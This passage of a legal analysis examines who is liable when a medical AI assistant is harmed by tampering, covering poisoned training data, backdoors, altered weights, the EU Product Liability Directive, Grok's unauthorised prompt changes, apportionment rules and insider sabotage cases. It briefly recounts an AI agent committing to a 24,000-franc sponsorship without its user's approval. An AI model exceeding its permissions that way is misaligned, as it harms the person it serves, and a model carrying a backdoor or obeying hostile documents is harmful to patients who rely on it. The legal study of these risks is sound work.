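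The taskforce's final Statement also discusses material contribution to damage, a principle that applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a claimant can then succeed even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. Courts already use the principle for industrial disease and clinical negligence, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI.

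*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each was necessary, and the ordinary test for factual cause would be enough. The principle of material contribution matters more with three contributors. Suppose three suppliers each carelessly deliver 150 poisoned examples to B, and a backdoor forms once there are 250. Any two deliveries are enough, so each supplier can say that the backdoor would have formed without its own. The principle stops all three from escaping liability this way.

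The patient would first have to prove that all three deliveries contributed. The principle does not help if the experts can't tell whether the cause was poisoned data or a hostile document, because those are alternative explanations.

Lawyers for injured people doubt that this flexibility is enough. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its response to the taskforce's draft, that uncertainty about causation would make law firms reluctant to take on these cases. It also pointed out that an injured person may own a device but have no access to its software, which makes a defect especially hard to investigate before the claim begins. The final Statement includes more on causation, but the patient still has to find a lawyer willing to bear the cost of arguing it.

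### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive still requires claimants to prove defect, damage and causation, but makes it easier for them to do so. The Directive would apply to the clinic case if, as supposed earlier, everything had happened a year later.

Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order B to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees B's fine-tuning data. It can also require B to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if B handed over millions of lines of unexplained logs. B can request evidence from the patient too.

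Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the assistant was defective in any of these situations:

- B fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered.
- The patient shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

Bad medical advice that sounds plausible may not be an obvious malfunction in the way an exploding glass bottle is. The safety requirements could become more useful, because under the Directive's recitals, a product counts as breaking them if it lacks a legally required ability to log its own operation. But the AI Act's logging duties would start too late for the patient, even on the later dates.

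Once the patient has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the injury if that kind of injury is typically consistent with the defect. For example, a delay in urgent treatment is typical of software that understates urgency.

The patient can also rely on a broader presumption of defect, causation or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals mention machine learning as an example. The patient must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The Directive does not define "likely", and courts will have to decide how far it falls short of ordinary proof, because the presumption would add almost nothing if the two standards were the same.

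B can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need evidence, not just the suggestion that someone might have tampered with the assistant. To escape liability because the defect arose after the sale, B would have to prove that it probably did. If nobody can tell whether the weights changed before or after the sale, that defence fails. In a negligence claim against B for failing to compare the hashes, the same uncertainty would count against the patient.

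The Directive helps the patient less when C has lost the evidence. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and C would not be a defendant under the Directive if it only used the assistant. The patient would need national rules to obtain C's logs, and missing logs would not create a presumption against B. The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. C may only have to keep its logs for a much shorter time.

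### When only the defendant has the logs

When only the company has the logs, it knows more than the court about whether an attack took place. It will probably produce the logs if they show an attack, but if they show that its own update caused the harm, it may instead suggest that someone tampered with the system and that the records are incomplete. A court should therefore be suspicious of a company that blames an attacker but produces no records. It should be less suspicious if the company can show that it kept logs and that an intruder erased them.

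Alleging tampering can also hurt the company. It may be admitting that its security failed, and under the EU Directive, blaming a third party does not reduce its liability for a defective product. The company is most tempted to allege tampering where an attacker's act can excuse it completely.

In 2025, the AI company xAI blamed an unauthorised change for the behaviour of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. On 14 May, Grok had begun inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and video games. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the comments stopped within hours, many of the replies were deleted, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

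VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced xAI's statement that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process. The prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads along with each user's question, so the change would have altered the input, x, but not the weights, W. xAI did not publish the altered text, name anyone or explain how the change got past review.

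Outsiders could test parts of this account. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press that the answers were so alike that someone must have hard-coded them (AP report carried by Newsday, 2025). The similarity was good evidence of a deliberate instruction, but it could not show whether the person who added it had permission.

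| xAI's account | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the prompt to produce a political response | The repetitive answers supported this, but xAI did not publish the altered text |
| The change took place at about 3:15 a.m. | Users could compare the time with surviving posts and screenshots |
| The change was unauthorised and bypassed review | Only xAI had the account records and approval history |
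| xAI would publish its prompts from then on | Anyone could read the published files but could not confirm that Grok was using them |

Grok's reply to one user included the claim that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompts. The reply did not independently confirm this, because a language model has no access to its company's personnel or approval records unless someone supplies them. Grok may have been repeating the public explanation.

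xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, when Grok briefly blocked results that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change. Babuschkin also wrote that the employee had thought the change would help, as quoted by Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*.

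An employee's motive can affect whether the employer is liable. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, which would normally include a misguided attempt to help. But in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not vicariously liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a personal grudge. xAI gave no motive for the May change. If someone injured by Grok's answers had sued in England, xAI would have held most of the evidence on whether the employee meant to help or hurt the company.

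Publishing the prompts was an improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight AI companies, xAI and Anthropic, published system prompts for their leading products. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok partly on a line in its prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". But Willison found that this line did not appear in xAI's published prompt history, and noted that xAI updated the files by hand. A signed log that automatically recorded each prompt when it went into use would have been much better evidence.

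In November 2025, Grok praised Musk effusively, calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" by users. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that the questions seemed straightforward and that the behaviour began around the time the model was updated. Those facts suggest an ordinary fault but don't prove it. To rule out hostile inputs, an investigator would need the complete conversations and the prompt Grok was using at the time, but xAI appeared to be deleting the posts.

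A regulator can order a company to keep evidence before anyone goes to court. In January 2026, after X users shared sexualised images of women and children, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The clinic's patient cannot issue such an order, but their lawyer can write to A, B and C at once, asking them to keep the logs, model files and document collection, and can ask a court to step in if they refuse.

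## Dividing the loss among developer, integrator, deployer and attacker

Suppose the patient proves that someone altered the weights between A and B. B was careless because it never compared the two hashes, and C was careless because no clinician read the assistant's replies before patients did. The attacker, B and C all contributed to one loss of 1,000,000 euros. The attacker may never be found, so a court has to decide how much of the loss B and C must pay.

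### The care each party owes

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. A's model is a pre-trained component of the assistant, so B, as the provider, would have to guard against tampering with it. The measures need only suit the circumstances and the risks, so a successful attack would not by itself prove a breach.

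A deployer such as C must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. A has its own cybersecurity duty only if its model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a "systemic risk". Article 15 did not bind B in March 2026, because it starts to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

Voluntary guidance is more detailed. NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 guide to secure development for generative AI, recommends that developers check data for signs of poisoning before training or fine-tuning on it, and record its provenance where known. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI. It requires developers who release model components to release hashes as well, so that others can check the components. Developers who train on public data must record where and when they obtained it,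 because poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all. Organisations that run AI systems must keep logs that would help investigate an incident.

A did what ETSI asks by publishing the model's hash. The standard would also count B as a developer, because B adapted the model. Publishing a hash does little good if nobody compares it with the file. Guidance on poisoned data is harder to turn into a test of carelessness, because A could screen its data as NIST recommends and still miss the poison, and the guide sets no share of poisoned documents that a careful developer must catch.

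A&O Shearman reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that, in England, an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has sent out updates to address risks of harm. The taskforce cites *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to owners who said thieves had taken their coins. The developers controlled the software and fixed its bugs.

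This could discourage B from sending security updates, but the law firm expects B to have a stronger incentive to send them, because withholding an update makes an injury more likely and may breach a duty that B owes anyway.

The taskforce also thinks professionals are likely to be in breach if they don't properly investigate an AI system before using it, especially if the system is new or comes from an untested supplier. C could hardly have inspected the weights itself, but it could have asked how B had checked the file B started from.

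### What standards count for in court

The patient's lawyer would like to show the court the ETSI standard and argue that B broke it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined how American courts have treated such arguments about other technologies in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. They searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that discussed industry or technical standards in connection with liability, then read the results and kept the 107 cases with a substantive discussion. The cases covered subjects ranging from ladders and bicycle helmets to power lines.

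They found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case in the defendant's favour, and that breaking one is rarely enough to make the defendant liable. In negligence cases, courts mostly treat standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The exceptions usually involve standards that have become law. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated industry standards only as evidence, but the breach of a government permit supported a finding of negligence as a matter of law.

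An industry can also be too slow to adopt a precaution. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two tugs liable. Proving that other integrators don't compare hashes either would therefore be of limited help to B.

The date of a standard also affects what it can be used to prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), a court refused to treat a standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry had known in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), another court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. ETSI published its standard about two months before B downloaded A's model, so the patient could use it to show what B should have known. Article 15 was not yet in force for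 B's product, but it could still be evidence that people in the field took poisoned components seriously.

A standard must also apply to the kind of defendant being sued. Some courts have excluded workplace safety rules from claims against manufacturers because the rules apply to employers. Article 15 is addressed to providers, so it would be weak evidence of whether C was careless. C's own procedures might be more useful. If they required a clinician to read every reply and C had dropped that review to save money, the patient could use this as evidence against C.

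In product liability claims, whether compliance with industry standards helps the defendant depends on the type of defect. *Church Insurance v. Trippe* (2005) treated industry standards as largely irrelevant to manufacturing defects, because a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. B therefore could not use its certificates to defend against a claim about the altered weights. Courts disagree about design defects, such as an assistant that obeys hidden instructions. Many let the jury consider compliance, but Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023) that a manufacturer can't use it to show that a design was safe.

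Many disputes in the sample were about whether the jury should hear the evidence. Courts have excluded experts who listed standards without applying them to the facts. An expert for the patient would have to explain why the ETSI standard covers a company in B's position and show that comparing 7c1e with e902 would have stopped the altered file.

The survey is a guide to which kinds of argument succeed, but not to how often they do. Hurwitz and Lu describe their sample as incomplete and too small for statistical analysis. They also disclose that they used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro to look for patterns in their case summaries and to write the first draft of the survey from Hurwitz's outline, and that Hurwitz then revised the draft. Some errors seem to remain. One footnote cites an *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.* from Michigan, which looks like a blend of a Pennsylvania case and a New York case that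 the article cites separately. A lawyer should check each decision before relying on it.

Courts have hardly tested any of this on AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida court let some product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, but the case reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could rule.

### How much the patient can collect

Suppose the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 25 per cent to B and 15 per cent to C. A has no share, because its published hash would have exposed the change.

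Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full 1,000,000 euros from B or from C, but not from both. The business that pays then has to recover what it can from the others. English law normally applies this rule when several wrongdoers cause a single, indivisible injury. The careless businesses therefore bear the risk that the attacker can't be found or can't pay.

Several-only liability puts that risk on the patient. Each party owes only its own share, so B owes 250,000 euros and C owes 150,000. The patient collects 400,000 and loses the other 600,000 unless someone finds the attacker and the attacker can pay.

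That result assumes the court counts the attacker's share, and American states differ on this. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a stranger shot a customer in a Wal-Mart car park. Florida's highest court did not let the businesses accused of poor security reduce their liability by blaming the gunman, because security was supposed to protect customers from people like him. If a court leaves out the attacker's share, B and C split the whole loss 25 to 15, so B owes 625,000 euros and C owes 375,000. The patient recovers everything if both can pay.

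California counts the attacker's share for some losses. Its defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), an appeal court let a bar count the fault of a man who had attacked a customer, which the jury had put at 75 per cent. If 700,000 euros of the clinic patient's loss were economic and 300,000 were for pain and suffering, the patient could collect:

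700,000 + (25% + 15%) × 300,000 = 820,000

Under several-only liability, counting the attacker's share means that a business would pay less for failing to prevent a worse attack. Juries can take intent into account, and they may well assign more than 60 per cent to someone who deliberately sabotaged medical software. If they assigned 90 per cent, the patient would collect only 100,000 euros.

Section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) covers a defendant who is liable for failing to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort". That defendant is jointly and severally liable for the attacker's share as well as its own, even in a state that otherwise uses several-only liability.

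Section 14 fits B well because comparing hashes is a precaution against altered files. B would therefore owe up to 850,000 euros, its own 250,000 plus the attacker's 600,000. C could argue that the section doesn't apply to it because a clinician reads replies to catch bad advice of every kind, most of it unrelated to attackers, so C did not fail to guard against a *specific* risk of sabotage. If the court agreed, C would owe only 150,000. If C had instead failed to secure its document collection, and a saboteur had used that failure to harm the patient, C would be in the same position as B.

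The parties may also dispute the attacker's intent. An attacker who wanted to harm patients has committed an intentional tort against them. One who altered the weights to embarrass A, without expecting anyone to get hurt, may not have committed one, and B could then argue that section 14 doesn't apply.

The table covers the case where the attacker pays nothing. The last column shows why the choice of rule matters even when the patient's total looks the same.

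| Rule | Most that B owes | Most that C owes | Patient's total | Patient's total if B is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Several-only, attacker's share counted | 250,000 | 150,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Several-only, attacker's share left out | 625,000 | 375,000 | 1,000,000 | 375,000 |
| Section 14, applied to B but not C | 850,000 | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |

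### Claims between the businesses

A business that has paid the patient more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others. In England, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the court award whatever is just and equitable, given each party's responsibility for the damage. If C paid the patient 1,000,000 euros and nobody found the attacker, the court might order B to reimburse 625,000. If the attacker were found and had enough money, C could instead recover 600,000 from the attacker and 250,000 from B.

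The right to contribution matters most to a deployer that did nothing wrong. According to A&O Shearman, the NHS Trust in the taskforce's example of a non-delegable duty could be liable for a faulty diagnostic tool despite taking every reasonable precaution, and would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer under the 1978 Act. The Act allows the court to order a complete indemnity, so a blameless C could ask B for all of the 1,000,000 euros. But C would pay first and carry the risk that B was insolvent. C would also need to show that B was liable to the patient, because the Act allows contribution only from someone who was.

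Contracts can change how the loss is divided, and the taskforce expects businesses in the AI supply chain to allocate liability mainly by contract. If B had promised to cover C's losses from any harm caused by altered weights (an indemnity), C could recover its full payment without arguing about percentages. More often, a supplier tries to limit what it owes. If B's contract validly capped its total liability to C, including for contribution, at 100,000 euros, C would bear 900,000 euros of the loss, even though the court thought B more to blame.

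The patient is not a party to that contract and could avoid the cap by suing B directly. Whom the patient sues could therefore decide which business bears most of the loss, even though the patient gets the same amount either way.

The law firm describes application developers as the "squeezed middle". C may have the bargaining power to demand an indemnity from B, but B downloaded A's weights from a public page, probably under a licence that disclaims all liability. If the fault had been poisoned data in A's training set, B might have had to pay C under the indemnity with no contractual claim against A. B could try to negotiate better terms with a commercial developer, or insure against that loss.

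The taskforce notes that when a business sues for its own losses, English courts can also reduce its damages for contributory negligence, for example if it ignored the supplier's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared. If C's staff had noticed strange advice in August and carried on using the assistant, B could raise this against C's claim for the cost of shutting the service down.

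If the case took place in 2027, the new EU Product Liability Directive's own rules for dividing the loss would apply. Under Article 12, businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect full compensation from B even if A's model was defective too. After paying, B could use Article 14 to pursue A under national law. If A was not liable under the Directive, for instance because it released its model outside any commercial activity, B would have no claim under Article 14.

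Article 12 makes an exception to protect small software companies. B can't claim against the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it released the component and B had agreed by contract to waive the claim. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most 10 million euros in annual turnover or total assets. If A met that definition, B's claim could depend on the wording of A's licence. B might argue that a general disclaimer, which it accepted by clicking a download button, was not an agreement to waive this particular right.

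These arrangements affect only the businesses, because the Directive doesn't allow a manufacturer to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. If C only used the assistant, Articles 12 and 14 don't apply to it, so any claim between B and C would depend on their contract and on national law.

### Recovering the loss from the attacker

If investigators identify the attacker, the patient can sue the attacker for a deliberate wrong, and B and C can seek contribution. The attacker may also face prosecution or another civil claim under computer-crime law, though that law fits some kinds of tampering better than others.

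SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg* reports on a talk at the Black Hat security conference by a group that included Siva Kumar and Albert from the 2018 legal analysis. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires either getting past a technical barrier or causing damage. In the speakers' view, only poisoning would count as damage. Someone who fools an unaltered model with an adversarial input has neither broken in nor damaged anything. Albert compared such attacks to Go Fish, a card game in which players learn about each other's hands by asking questions.

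The Supreme Court narrowed the first route in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to access information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a bad purpose. An engineer at A who had permission to open the weights would therefore not break that part of the Act by opening them for sabotage. The separate offence of intentionally causing damage without authorisation would fit better, because the Act defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data or a program.

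In the clinic case, an attacker who broke in to change the file on A's download page would clearly have committed an offence. It is much less clear that posting a false comment on a public website would be one, because the site allowed comments and A used a crawler to copy them. The same difficulty arises if C's system automatically imported a hostile document from a site where anyone could post.

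English law may apply more broadly. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The court held that a company that accepts emails does not consent to emails sent to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a developer that copies public web pages does not consent to text planted to corrupt its model. The argument is weaker than in *Lennon* because the attacker sent nothing to the developer.

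Even where the American Act applies, it may help the businesses more than the patient. Victims can bring civil claims in some circumstances, but the Act defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating the attack and restoring systems, and losses from interrupted service. B and C have losses like these, but the patient's lost income and medical bills are less likely to qualify.

#### Two Chinese cases about insiders

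A Chinese court has convicted an algorithm engineer named Wang for damaging AI models. According to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), he logged in to servers that his department had stopped using, opened another department's folder and entered a command that deleted everything in it. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, including models for generating 3D images and their training data. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months and had to pay the company just over 204,000 yuan. A Beijing court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026.

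Wang said he had deleted the files by mistake, believing the servers were abandoned. *北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026) reports that prosecutors countered this with his chat messages, so the proof of intent came from outside the model, as it does with poisoned data. He had been using the company's computers to train a model for an outsider, and the prosecutors concluded that he wanted to free up space for that work.

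The offence requires a "computer information system", and prosecutors in the case argued that an AI model is one because it combines hardware, software and data. That reasoning could cover someone who secretly edits weights, though Wang's crime was much easier to recognise because it halted the other department's work. The compensation matched the company's audited costs, about 160,000 yuan in wages and 40,000 in computing, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker would owe an injured member of the public.

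The other case was a civil claim by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had deliberately attacked its model training (Insurance Journal, 2024). ByteDance, which had dismissed him, said rumours of losses above $10 million were seriously exaggerated.

The two sides give very different accounts in 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Tian admits he interfered with another intern's program about five times over ten days, using code that ChatGPT helped him write. He says he was reacting to how that intern treated colleagues. A document backed by three named former colleagues describes four months of disruption to two projects. The team had trouble telling the sabotage from faults in the hardware, data or settings. On 30 July 2024, they found altered data-loading code on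 one machine, and the machine's records showed logins only by its owner and Tian. They say they found more suspicious code in Tian's folder the next day.

How long the sabotage lasted matters for compensation. If some of the failed training runs had ordinary causes, ByteDance could not blame Tian for all the wasted computing and staff time.

The trial court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan tort claim and its demand for a public apology. A ruling seen by Bloomberg also ordered him to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

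ByteDance recovered something because it had a contract with the person it accused. The speakers at Black Hat also thought contract claims might serve companies better than hacking law, since well-drafted terms of service can prohibit any kind of attack. But a stranger who altered the file on its way from A to B might never have agreed to any terms, and the patient has no contract with that person. Without a contract, the claim would have to be in tort, the kind ByteDance lost at trial.

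## Proposals for who should bear the risk of tampering

The rules for dividing a loss also affect how much businesses spend on preventing one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that tampering with a model will cause a loss of 10,000,000 euros. A yearly check costing 50,000 euros would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The expected loss would fall by 80,000 euros a year, from 100,000 to 20,000, which is more than the check costs.

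A business that would bear the whole loss therefore gains 30,000 euros a year by paying for the check. But a business that would bear only a quarter, as B did in the clinic case, would spend 50,000 euros to save 20,000, so it will skip the check. At these prices, the check pays for itself only if the business bears at least 62.5 per cent of the loss. Four businesses with a quarter each could split the cost at 12,500 euros apiece, but they would have to find each other and agree on a contract, and A may not know that C exists.

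A business also can't lose more than it has. If it has only 2,000,000 euros in assets, the check saves it 16,000 euros a year, even if the law makes it liable for the full loss. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that must pay the full loss can charge less to customers who make the check.

The choice of rule matters little for quick precautions. Comparing two hashes takes minutes, so B had reason enough to do it even if it bore only a small share of the loss. The choice matters more for expensive measures, such as screening A's training data.

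### Strict liability for developers

Under strict liability, A would pay for the harm its model caused no matter how careful it had been. The law professor Gabriel Weil supports this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and would add punitive damages beyond the claimant's own loss. He argues that an AI disaster could cost more than any company could pay afterwards, so courts should charge companies for that risk when a smaller, related harm occurs.

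American law applies strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous even when everyone takes care. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI qualifies because its guardrails will always be imperfect. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work through technical research to decide what precautions were reasonable.

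This would help the patient most if poisoned data caused the harm, because they would no longer have to prove that careful screening would have removed the data. A is the business best placed to screen the data, and liability for the full 80,000 euros would give it a reason to do so.

However, even under strict liability, the attacker's crime might excuse A. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft, but Alaska's highest court still held the businesses responsible for the store strictly liable. The traditional English rule is different. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), the occupier of a building was not strictly liable for a flood because a stranger had deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. A legislature that wanted A to pay for harm caused by sabotage would need to state this in the statute.

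Porcaro's version might also not apply to A, because he suggests holding a model's hosting provider and user jointly and severally liable, and C is both in the clinic case. He concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical harm, which would include the patient's injury but not stolen data.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. One patient's injury falls far below this threshold, but the bill adds up harm over any 12-month period, so a poisoned model that misadvised patients at hundreds of clinics could reach it. Integrators and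 deployers would be exempt from this liability, though B could still be liable in negligence for ignoring the hashes.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make the developer liable as a manufacturer "unless a third party substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. Attacks on model files are well known, so a stranger's edits might count as foreseeable and leave A liable for the edited copy. The bill's statement of purpose omits "unforeseeably" and mentions only substantial alteration, which would make it much easier for A to avoid liability.

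### Full liability for deployers

Making C pay for everything would be simplest for the patient, who could sue C without having to find out where the tampering happened. C chose the assistant, controls the document collection and can have a clinician read the replies. C could then try to recover its losses from B and A by contract.

C can do little about the weights or A's training data. If C bears the 10,000,000-euro loss but only A can make the 50,000-euro check, A has no reason to make it unless C pays for it. A large hospital group might manage that, but a single clinic probably couldn't. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The Institute for Law & AI recommends joint and several liability for AI harms, and some limits on powerful developers' use of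 indemnities. Under those rules, C would still be a convenient defendant, but A would find it harder to contract out of its share.

### Negligence combined with regulation

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers, partly because AI models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. Under strict liability, developers would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, so they might hold back useful models. The argument fits A's free release well, since B, C and most of C's patients gain from it.

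Under negligence law, the only question is whether a precaution was worth taking. American courts often use the test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The 50,000-euro check would prevent an expected loss of 80,000 euros, so skipping it would be careless.

Ramakrishnan also wants courts to bring a malfunction doctrine into negligence law. If a model "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance", the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. A model that told a patient with urgent symptoms to wait at home might meet that standard. The jury could still decide that an attacker was to blame and that the company had taken enough care.

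The proposal depends on regulation before any harm occurs, because liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. If A searches its training data and finds poisoned data that it can't fully remove, the patient's lawyer can use the results against it, so A may prefer not to look. Ramakrishnan would therefore give government bodies or neutral experts the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks. An inspector could ask how A screens its sources and who can edit its weights.

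The main difficulty with tampering is estimating the numbers. The invented example assumes everyone knows that the check cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Nobody has comparable figures for poisoned training data, so a court applying the *Carroll Towing* test would be guessing. Regulators would face the same problem when deciding how much screening to require, although they could collect data from many companies.

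### Reliance on existing law

Legislatures could also leave the matter to the courts. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main routes to compensation in the near term, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for the purpose, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

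Tampering is a fairly good test of that view. Judges have long decided whether someone whose carelessness made a crime possible should pay for it, as in *Stansbie* and *Dittman*. They can treat B's failure to compare two hashes more severely than A's failure to spot false text among billions of documents, without a statute defining either failure.

But courts only develop the law when someone brings a case and it doesn't settle. Until then, A, B and C can't tell what share of a loss they would bear, so they can't work out whether a precaution is worth the money. Existing law also has gaps that judges may be unable to fill. For example, British product liability rules don't cover downloaded software.

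### Two methods for dividing fault

Whichever rule applies, a court that finds several parties at fault needs a way to compare them. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose drawing a causal graph. Its nodes are the people, organisations and AI systems involved, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label, such as "design choice", and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. The weight is a judgment about how much that link matters for liability.

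The court examines the AI system only for evidence about the humans behind it. The system's goals are evidence of their intent, its predictions are evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of the care they took.

In the main example, a user asks an AI agent for a market report, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer had rewarded the agent for speed over legal compliance, ignored the system's warnings and installed a weak filter, so the developer's arrow is heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions.

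A known attacker would fit into the graph much like that second user. An attacker who may not exist is harder to include, because the weights measure how much a link matters, not how likely it is to exist. In the clinic case, a court would need a separate graph for each of the four explanations and another method for choosing among them.

Tampering can also distort the evidence. Mukherjee and Chang treat the goals implicit in a fine-tuning dataset as a sign of what its makers wanted. If an attacker slipped harmful examples into B's dataset, the graph could make the attacker's purpose look like B's. An expert would first have to establish that B chose those examples, which is the point in dispute.

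Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, relies on the log of what the human and the AI system did. The framework divides interactions into three types:

- In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product liability applies.
- In collaboration, either the human sets a goal and the AI chooses how to reach it, or the AI gives advice and the human acts on it.
- In autonomous drift, the AI pursues something the human never asked for, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

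In one real incident, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. To classify such a step, a court would use the log to determine whether the human had set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation. The sponsorship was an unauthorised way of pursuing the man's own goal, so it was collaboration rather than drift. The developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent commit to the payment without his approval.

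The clinic's patient acted on the assistant's advice, which is closest to the second kind of collaboration, so liability would depend largely on whether the assistant made its uncertainty and sources clear. That test is sensible for an honest mistake, but it reveals little about sabotage, because a poisoned model could display an ordinary warning.

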